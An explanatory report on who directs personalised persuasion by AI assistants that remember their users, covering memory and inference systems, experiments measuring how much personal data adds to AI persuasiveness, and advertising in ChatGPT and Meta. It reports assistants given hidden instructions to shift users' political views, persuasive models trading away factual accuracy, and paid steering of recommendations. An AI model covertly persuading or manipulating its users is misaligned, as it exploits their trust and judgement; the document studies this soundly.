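# Who Should Direct Personalised Persuasion by AI Systems That Know Their Users

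## What does it mean to direct an AI system that knows its user?

AI assistants are products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions, give advice and, increasingly, carry out tasks for their users. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text. Since 2024, the companies that run these assistants, called providers, have added features that carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. Some assistants can now also draw on a user's email, photographs and search history. Personalised persuasion is communication that uses such information to change what a particular person believes, wants or does. Salespeople and doctors have long practised it. Assistants bring it into a very large number of private conversations, most of which pass through a few companies. This raises the governance question of who may decide what an assistant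 persuades its user of.

Even a small purchase can raise this question. Woodward (2026), a vice-president at Google, describes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size of the family's 2019 Honda minivan. Woodward asked Gemini, Google's assistant, which gave the specifications and suggested one option for daily driving and another for all weathers. It referred to the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in Google Photos, and added ratings and prices for each option.

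Woodward tells the story to promote the product, and nothing in it suggests that the advice was bad. But the story doesn't show whose goal shaped the advice. The assistant could equally have suggested an all-weather tyre, in the same words, because the customer wanted one that suited the family's driving, because a tyre maker wanted to sell that model, or because Google wanted to show that connecting one's photographs is useful.

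The director of an assistant's persuasion is the party whose goal decides what the assistant tries to persuade its user of. Steering means favouring one option over others in what the assistant selects, orders or says. Personalisation means changing what the assistant says, or how it says it, using the user model, which is whatever the system stores or infers about one person. An assistant can steer without personalising, for example by naming the same tyre brand first to every customer. It can also personalise without steering, for example by explaining load ratings more simply to a novice.

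Persuasion can also happen without anyone directing it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, deliberately leaving out intent. One of its cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, although nobody at Google had meant the model to convince him of this.

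### How a system builds a user model

Formally, personalisation is a small change. An LLM produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word given the words so far, *p*(next word | words so far). In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) write the personalised version as *p*(next word | words so far, user). The added term describes the user but does not specify the purpose of the output, so Kirk and colleagues do not claim that a personalised model serves what its user would endorse on reflection.

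The simplest material for that extra term is what users write for the purpose, such as standing instructions about their work or the tone they prefer. Saved memories are the next simplest. ChatGPT has had them since April 2024, as short notes written during a conversation, and a user can ask for one ("remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July"). *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories and found that users had requested only 84 of them, about 4%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) similarly found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of entries unprompted among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" or "note that", so they would have counted an oddly worded request as automatic,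 but such requests are probably too rare to change the result much.

The content of the notes matters more for persuasion than their number. Dash and colleagues estimate that 52% held psychological information, meaning desires, beliefs, emotions or intentions. Their example is a note that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. About 7% held special category data, such as health or religion, which European law protects more strictly, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details unless asked. These shares are approximate because an LLM labelled the notes, and it agreed with human annotators on the legal categories 74% of the time. Zaman and Hoque add that ChatGPT tended to record a passing symptom as a lasting diagnostic trait.

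Newer systems rely less on separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in 2025 and rebuilt in 2026, that goes through many past chats and writes a running summary of the user. Its example is a shopping question about automatic flash metering for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist covering several manufacturers. With memory, it identified the user's Sony camera, housing and flashes and recommended one trigger by part number. The second answer is more useful, but it also narrowed the competing products to one and relied heavily on web pages belonging to Backscatter, the company whose trigger it recommended.

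According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Gemini 3 could work with a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but a user's accumulated email and photographs often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google handles this with "context packing", in which software searches the user's connected accounts, picks out pieces that seem relevant to the request and gives them to the model. For a restaurant request, those might be a hotel booking, a flight time and past reservations. In any one conversation, the model therefore works from a selection of the user's data, and whoever designs the selection process has some influence over the advice.

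An AI system can also infer traits that nobody stated. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) has an LLM read a transcript and list stable attributes of the user, each with a reason and a confidence score. The paper's research prompt calls for as many attributes as possible, including "very speculative but plausible" ones scored between 0.1 and 0.29.

Such inference works well for some people and badly for others. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users, removed the messages in which people described themselves, and had an open LLM infer personal attributes from what remained. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the LLM scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It mistook half of the women for men, partly because it treated technical content as a sign of a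 male author, and it placed no user aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. Mistaken inferences can still shape the advice a system gives. Google reports that Gemini may see hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course and treat a parent as a golf enthusiast when the parent goes only to watch a son play, or may propose an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.

It is unsettled whether a model also represents its user internally, even without a written record. In 2024, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) weakens this evidence by showing that counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations predict those traits with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, without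 a language model. The probes may therefore have detected little more than wording. A proper test would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the trait.

### What the user can see and edit

Control thins out as the user model moves from statement to inference.

| Part of the user model | Origin | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The user writes them | Read and rewrite them in full |
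| Saved memories | A request, or automatic saving | Read and delete individual entries |
| Memory summary | Background synthesis of past chats | Read and correct the highlights |
| Connected accounts | Email, photographs, search and viewing history | Disconnect the account |
| Inferences within a reply | The model's processing of all the above | Object once an inference shows in an answer |

Even the visible layers are incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges in its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not show every factor behind it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less but leaves the underlying chat or email in place. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Google tells Gemini users that to remove a fact they must both delete every chat that contains it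 and disconnect the app it came from, since either step alone can leave the fact available. Users can find out why the Oklahoma trips came up, but they mostly cannot find out which traits the system inferred and did not mention.

### Where someone can direct the influence

The provider decides in training which replies to reward. OpenAI scores its memory system partly on whether the model uses stored facts correctly. The makers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, instead optimised for the number of conversational turns per session. Burtell and Woodside cite an in-house figure of 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. An objective set in training affects every later conversation, but users won't see it stated on the screen.

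Hidden instructions are cheaper and quicker to change. A provider, or a business that builds a product on the provider's model, can place text the user never sees before the conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that runs from the company's own rules through developers to users. OpenAI explains there that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up ruling on a very broad range of moral questions. A model that follows the chain is predictable, but its advice serves the user only as far as the instructions ranked above the user's allow.

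An assistant can also influence its user through the options it presents, even if everything it says is true. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* imagines Layla, who has signed up for a boxing class. Her assistant offers a few pieces of equipment that fit her monthly budget and will arrive in time. She wonders whether these are good products or just the advertised ones, but buys because the class is on Monday. If a seller paid for a place on the shortlist, Layla was steered by the selection of products, before the assistant wrote anything to her.

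Advertisers can pay for a labelled slot beside an AI system's answer or for influence over its wording. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that paid influence on a reply makes it hard for a user to tell whether a recommendation has a commercial motive. It also objects to separate slots, because they give a provider reason to maximise the time people spend in the product. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument suits it commercially. Still, paying for wording differs from paying for a slot, because the advertiser buys part of the advice rather than the user's attention at a chosen moment.

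Users can disconnect an account, switch off personalisation for one chat or open a temporary chat. Nearly all of their settings control data. The main exception is custom instructions, where a user can state an aim, such as "keep me under budget". But these instructions cannot reveal or overrule a competing aim that someone else has set at a higher level.

### Four candidates for director

Return to the tyre shop and suppose that each candidate in turn had its way.

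An advertiser, such as a tyre manufacturer, wants the AI system to name its own tyre. The Oklahoma photographs would identify a customer worth paying to reach and supply the argument that sells the tyre.

The provider's aim depends on how it earns its money. A provider that relies on subscriptions wants a satisfied customer who renews, while one that takes a commission wants a sale. Either way, it gains when the customer is convinced that linking more accounts is worthwhile.

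A user buying tyres wants the right size at a fair price before reaching the counter. Users also have conflicting aims. Someone paying off a debt may want the assistant to argue for the cheaper tyre even when the more expensive one appeals to them. A user-set goal is an aim that the user has chosen and authorised the assistant to pursue by influencing them.

A public authority might want the safest tyre mentioned first, because other people share the road. Or it might leave the recommendation alone and only restrict what the others may do. Control over what the system says is the more worrying role, because a channel used for road-safety advice can also be used for political persuasion. Burtell and Woodside imagine a companion chatbot that asks its user about a televised debate and then casts doubt on one candidate's competence, in terms tailored to that user.

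Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertising would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with advertising would also consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic concedes that the two objectives, helping the user and selling to them, may often agree. Good advice in one conversation is therefore weak evidence about who directs the assistant.

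### Data, goal and method

Debate about assistants tends to merge three questions that can have different answers: who holds the data, who chooses the goal, and who may choose the method.

A change at Google in October 2026 shows how the first two can differ. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, reports that Google still does not use Gmail, Drive or Photos content to personalise advertising by default, but may now do so where users have connected that content to Google services that carry personalised ads. Google also says it does not give advertisers a user's name or email address without permission. The data therefore stays where it was and advertisers need never see it, but Google may now use it for a new purpose. A user who worried only about who could read their emails has lost nothing, but one who connected them to get better restaurant suggestions has reason to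 object.

A user who chooses a goal does not necessarily agree to every method of pursuing it. Someone who asks for help sticking to a budget has not agreed that the assistant may use what it has stored about their fear of failure to motivate them. Some ways of pursuing a welcome goal may be manipulative, meaning that they bypass or exploit the person's judgement. One party can set the goal while another limits the methods. Google, for instance, says that Gemini aims not to make proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as a user's health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. Kirk and colleagues ask what the proper bounds of personalisation are and who decides them. The answers may differ for data, goals and methods.

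### How a conversation differs from a page of results

Search engines and social feeds also profile people and take money to favour one thing over another. According to Dash and colleagues, the difference is that these older platforms mostly mediate between people who make content and people who consume it, while an assistant takes part in the exchange and can craft arguments and frame choices for its user. A search page shows rival links, and its users have learned to expect sponsored ones among them, whereas an assistant may give a single recommendation with reasons and can respond if the user objects.

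According to Anthropic, people also tell assistants more than they would type into a search box. But when Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT, Google Search and YouTube histories of 212 Indian users, they found that search queries revealed religion and income more readily, while conversations were better at revealing age, education and voting preference.

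## How much does knowing a person add to an AI's power to persuade?

What people tell an assistant gives whoever directs it extra power over them only if the assistant persuades better with that information than without it. This personalisation gain is easy to confuse with the total effect, which is how far a conversation with an AI system moves people compared with a neutral conversation or none. The gain is the part of the total effect that would be lost if the system had no user model. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 on a 100-point scale after a neutral chat, 60 after a persuasive one, and 61 when the persuading system also has personal data. The total effect with personal data is then 11 points, of which 1 point is the personalisation gain.

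How much personal data adds to an AI's power to persuade matters to anyone who wants to limit the power of whoever directs it. Privacy rules could remove most of that power if most of it came from personal data, but would leave it nearly intact if it came from the way a provider trains and instructs its model. To measure what personal data adds, researchers must give it to some AI persuaders at random and withhold it from otherwise identical ones. Several of the best-known results come from experiments that made other comparisons.

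### Early experiments on tailoring

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals aimed at particular traits, such as extraversion or a strong concern for fairness. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, 30 of the 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. But most of these tests measured whether, for example, extraverts preferred the advertisement written for extraverts, and that preference can arise as easily because a mismatched advertisement puts people off as because a matched one appeals to them.

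Only the last sub-study compared personalised messages with generic ones. The researchers already had personality scores for its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement suited to their most pronounced trait. Participants didn't buy anything, but used a slider to show how much they would pay. For a weekend in Rome, where the slider ran to $2,000, people who saw a personalised advertisement said they would pay $117 more than people who saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, where it ran to $150, the difference was about $5 and could easily have been due to chance.

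*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated real political advertisements from Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness to experience. But rating a message as persuasive is only weak evidence of a changed mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing what they donated.

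In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied live debates rather than written messages. They paired 900 participants with either another participant or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds of increasing a participant's agreement were 81.2% higher for GPT-4 with those facts than for a human opponent without them.

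That figure combines the effects of switching from a human to GPT-4 and of adding personal data. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds of persuading were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Dividing GPT-4's odds ratio with the facts by its ratio without them gives a personalisation gain of roughly 49% in odds, which only just reached statistical significance. The same six facts gave human debaters no detectable advantage. Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not win by supplying a lot of information. Personal relevance may have mattered more in that format than it does in an ordinary chat.

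### Personal data compared with training and information

Much larger experiments found a far smaller gain. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 LLMs instructed to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of personalising. They put the participant's starting opinion and written reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations accompanied by nine further demographic and political facts about each participant, and used all this data to choose the most persuasive of several draft replies. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

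The same experiments measured what other changes to the persuader were worth.

| Change to the AI persuader | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
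| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and personal data accounted for about a twentieth of that. Information density mattered much more. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, so personal data added about as much as one or two extra claims.

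Adapting to a person may still make an AI more persuasive. Even the models without personal data received the participant's objections over an average of seven turns and could answer them, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of having personal data in advance. Adaptation during the chat may explain part of the advantage that conversations had over written messages.

These results suggest that whoever trains and instructs a model has more persuasive power than whoever only holds the data. That need not be a large company. Using the persuasion-predicting model to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The gains also tended to come with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other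 instructions.

Two smaller studies fit this ranking, although neither isolates how much personalisation adds. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts, which drew on each reader's profile, moved opinion no more than a neutral text did. By contrast, training another model on persuasive arguments raised its effect by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary).

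*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements by LLMs with advertisements by human experts. When both tailored their advertisements to people high in openness or neuroticism, participants chose the LLM's version 51.1% of the time, in effect a tie. In a separate experiment, the advertisements used appeals meant to work on anyone, such as authority or scarcity, and participants chose the LLM's version 59.1% of the time. The LLM's advantage thus appeared without personalisation, but the second experiment also used different materials and added images, so the two percentages do not show how much personalisation contributed.

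### How far an AI can persuade a stranger

The total effect, meanwhile, has turned out to be large, though the evidence looked unremarkable as recently as May 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies published up to then and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people, though results varied widely. Most of those studies used models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families, and several tested single written messages.

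Experiments with newer models have superseded that finding. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against people with strong incentives to win, including 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. None of the 275 individual human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

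The persuaders and the participants were strangers, so this advantage did not depend on a remembered relationship. It seems to have come from volume, as the AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Whether participants felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation.

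The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence. The sums were small and participants had only just received them, so the result is weak evidence about large or regular payments.

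The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. Anyone directing an AI to influence people lastingly would probably have to make it keep returning to the subject.

### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

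An assistant that people use every day has many chances to return to a subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a provider could change users' political views by giving an assistant hidden instructions. They built an assistant and had participants use it for four weeks to build trust. They then divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups for eight more weeks.

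One group used an assistant instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a shift too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the policy, those shifts would have come to about 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote.

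The covert version failed partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, since the estimate rose only to 0.068 when Velez and colleagues adjusted for who had actually received a persuasive conversation. The treatment was also weak when people did receive it, because the sentences naming the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

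People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, but they did not send noticeably fewer messages during the study.

This is good evidence that a provider could not quietly swing an election by adding a paragraph to an assistant's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a more determined provider, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and Velez and colleagues did not train the models for persuasion, which the 2025 experiments had found effective. However, they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they would expect even smaller effects in a prominent election.

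### Thin profiles, rich memory and long acquaintance

The low estimates of how much personalisation adds come mostly from studies that used little information about each person. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most studies tailor messages to a person's opinions or demographics, and cites an argument by the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that this should not work on people who care little about those facts about themselves. For example, someone who rarely thinks about being 45 has no particular reason to be convinced by an argument aimed at 45-year-olds. A real assistant may have much more useful information, such as the note about fear of failure that Dash and colleagues found among ChatGPT's saved memories.

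This objection has some indirect support. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the comments that change it, and asked LLMs to predict which comments would succeed. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score, which rewards finding the successful comments without flagging too many failures, was 33% without information about the person and 47% with a profile built from their relevant past posts. The improvement was much smaller, from 0.65 to 0.68, on a measure of how well the model ranked successful comments above unsuccessful ones.

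More information did not always help. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 25% to about 11% or lower when the model was given general summaries of a person's history. Choosing the relevant memories therefore matters a good deal. Even a model that can predict whether an argument will work may not be able to write one that does.

An appeal based on wrong information about a person can be less persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals personalised to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Zaman and Garimella showed that LLMs often infer age and gender wrongly, so whoever directs the persuasion will lose some of the gain from personalisation if they rely on inferred traits.

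The best evidence on memory over time comes from Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells a personalised assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. Over the five days, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and rate it as more competent, but the changes were equal across all three versions, so they came from repeated contact rather than from what the chatbot knew about them.

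Personalisation made people less inclined to take advice after the first session. Both personalised groups reported lower uptake than the control group, by about 0.4 standard deviations, though the questionnaire group caught up over the week. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That explanation fits the questionnaire group better than the memory group, because on the first day the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember and differed from the control group's only in its instructions to personalise.

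The number of personal details that people disclosed rose faster with the chatbot with memory, although they did not report being more open. This exploratory finding was small, but it could matter to whoever directs the system, because it suggests that knowledge of a user may help an AI learn more about them even when that knowledge adds little to persuasion.

### Opinions and purchases

Most of these experiments concern politics, and results may differ when someone is shopping. Covert persuasion about basic income failed largely because conversations offered few openings to raise the subject, whereas a customer who asks which tyres to buy has already raised it. In a side experiment closer to the shopping case, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view.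 The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

People may also hold weaker views about tyre brands than about public policy, and a purchase can follow within minutes, before the effect fades. The political results may therefore not apply to commerce. Experiments with sponsored options test commercial persuasion directly.

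The gain from personalisation could also differ between products. Matz and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why tailoring worked for the trip to Rome but not for sneakers: a holiday has more aspects to match to a person, and people take more care over expensive choices. They cannot separate the two effects because they tested only one product of each kind.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested whether an assistant told to persuade its users towards a fixed goal does better with months of real memories about them than without. The 2025 political experiments varied the personal data, but the data were thin and each measured effect came from a single conversation. Akbulut and colleagues varied memory, but their chatbot had no product or policy to promote. Velez and colleagues' experiment included both a persuasive goal and several weeks of use. However, they asked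 participants in every group who already used an assistant to bring a summary it had written about them, so their comparison does not measure what the summaries added.

Researchers also do not know whether the effects of repeated open persuasion would accumulate or wear off, or whether training a model for persuasion would teach it to use detailed knowledge of a user better than present models do. The studies so far have measured opinions, stated prices and gifts of up to £1, but not whether people would change a pension or a course of medical treatment on an assistant's advice.

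The most important gap in the evidence may be timing. Among participants in the covert group who had an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. That comparison was not randomised, so it can only suggest that recent persuasion has a larger effect. An assistant with access to a calendar and email could detect when its user is about to vote or renew an insurance policy, but no experiment has measured what a director would gain from timing persuasion to such moments.

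## Who directs consumer assistants today?

Advertisers can already buy some control over when they reach users. In *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a help page for advertisers, OpenAI offers to reach users "as they explore, compare, and decide" within a conversation. OpenAI says advertisers cannot buy any part of ChatGPT's answer. The provider directs the answer, and advertisers pay for the space below it. Other companies set different limits on what advertisers can buy, and in most cases users have only the company's word for what those limits are.

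### The spread of ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March and had launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*, reported a further expansion, which Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) dated to Monday 24 August. OpenAI added 26 more countries in October, bringing the total to 89 according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, or 83 according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Both report that more than 100,000 advertisers have used the system, and The Information reports that there were 20,000 in late August.

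Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. At the end of August, its annualised ad revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Expanding into new countries would not be enough to increase that a hundredfold, so OpenAI has a strong reason to make each conversation worth more to advertisers.

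ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans or in business and education accounts. According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads also don't appear in Temporary Chats or in accounts belonging to under-18s. OpenAI identifies under-18s by their stated age and by a prediction based on such things as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. The February test covered only logged-in users, but the help page now also mentions ads for logged-out users.

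### How OpenAI chooses an ad

An advertiser writes the ad, sets a maximum bid and supplies "context hints", which describe the conversations where the product might be relevant. A tyre maker might enter "people planning a long drive or asking about tyre sizes". When a user sends a message, OpenAI's ad system compares the available ads with the topic and apparent intent of the conversation. If the user has ad personalisation on, the system can also use past chats, saved memories and ads the user has clicked or hidden.

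The system then runs what OpenAI calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. The winner of a second-price auction usually pays about the minimum needed to beat the runner-up, and the weighting lets a well-matched ad win against a higher bid. OpenAI suggests that advertisers paying by the click start with a maximum of $3 to $5. Advertisers can also have the system look for people likely to convert, meaning to buy or sign up. The winning ad appears below the answer with a label, a picture and the advertiser's name.

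OpenAI has changed its public description of how it chooses among advertisers. In its February announcement, it told users that when there were several advertisers, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. Its current help page lists relevance and bids as factors.

OpenAI launched ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland without personalising them. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes such an arrangement, in which the ad depends on the current topic, a rough location and the type of device. OpenAI will ask users to opt in before it uses anything more. A user who asks about mattresses may see a mattress ad, but unless they have opted in, the ad will not reflect what ChatGPT remembers about their bad back.

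OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, and it does not currently accept political ads. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), its safeguards also cover emotionally vulnerable contexts. These rules restrict where ads appear more than which products they promote. Some health companies may advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI presents WeightWatchers as one of its success stories, with a cost per new customer through ChatGPT 15.3% below the company's benchmark for paid search. OpenAI also decides whether a request for low-calorie dinners counts as cooking or as personal health.

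### What advertisers learn, and what OpenAI learns

OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name or email address. They get totals, such as the number of views and clicks. If OpenAI keeps this promise, an advertiser learns much less about an individual than the phrase "personalised advertising" might suggest.

Advertisers can also report purchases and sign-ups back to OpenAI, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* lists companies such as LiveRamp and Tealium that make this easier. OpenAI can use the reports to work out which ads lead to sales. The arrangement protects users from thousands of advertisers but gives more user information to OpenAI, which also produces ChatGPT's answers.

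Advertisers can also supply their own lists of people. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes a test in which the technology news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT. In both, it told readers that ChatGPT isn't private and that OpenAI hires people to read users' chats. It used context hints to target people discussing privacy, AI or current technology. OpenAI ran the ads even though they criticised the company.

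While setting up the campaign, 404 Media found that almost anyone who buys an ad can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI checks them against its accounts and lets the advertiser target the people it finds. Cox notes that this is fairly standard in the advertising industry, but doubts that most ChatGPT users know about it.

Cox gives the minimum list size as 25,000 entries, but OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires 25,000 matched users, counted after OpenAI has removed duplicates and addresses that don't belong to a ChatGPT user. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to keep people from seeing an ad. If a list is large enough, they can also multiply their bid for the people on it by 0.1 to 10, for example raising a $4 maximum to $20 for customers they particularly want. OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24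 hours, but the advertiser can keep using the audience made from it.

The minimum list size stops an advertiser from aiming at one named person. It does less to stop an advertiser from reaching people at a sensitive moment, because OpenAI describes no similar minimum for how many people on the list must then have a relevant conversation. For example, an approved insurer could upload a list of customers whose policies expire next month and add a context hint about switching insurers. The insurer would not see which customers had that conversation, but its ad could still appear while they were having it.

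OpenAI does little to help users understand this. Its help page for users says that ads rely on information that "stays within ChatGPT", and alludes to customer lists only by mentioning advertisers' "targeting selections". OpenAI promises not to use other chats or ad history when personalisation is off, but does not mention lists. However, it tells advertisers to avoid lists in Europe while personalised ads are unavailable there, which suggests that it regards lists as a form of personalisation.

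### Advertisers that hold the conversation

On 16 September OpenAI began testing an ad format that gives advertisers a much larger role. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). The user can describe what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the company's website. OpenAI keeps this chat separate from the original one and from what it calls ChatGPT's independent answers.

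The advertiser openly directs a Sponsored Agent and can use it to persuade people in open conversation. In experiments by Hackenburg, Velez and their colleagues, such conversations changed political opinions more than written messages or hidden arguments did. Neither team tested a sales agent, and a person who clicks on an ad for tyres is probably partly persuaded already. But if the results carry over to shopping, the labelled agent could influence purchases more than a hidden bias in ChatGPT's own answers would.

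The label helps the user recognise a sales conversation, but the user may struggle to tell the two voices apart when both appear in the same app and have a similar style. ChatGPT can't see the ads on the screen by default, but users can bypass this separation by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" to share an ad and discuss it. OpenAI promises that advertisers have no influence over ChatGPT's reply.

### How other companies divide control

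Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta excluded conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and a few similar subjects, and did not initially apply the change in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Users elsewhere could adjust their ad preferences, but could not opt out of this use of their conversations while still using the assistant.

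This arrangement uses the conversation as a source of data without changing the assistant's answer. Users may find this harder to notice than an ad under a reply, because the boots appear later and in a different app.

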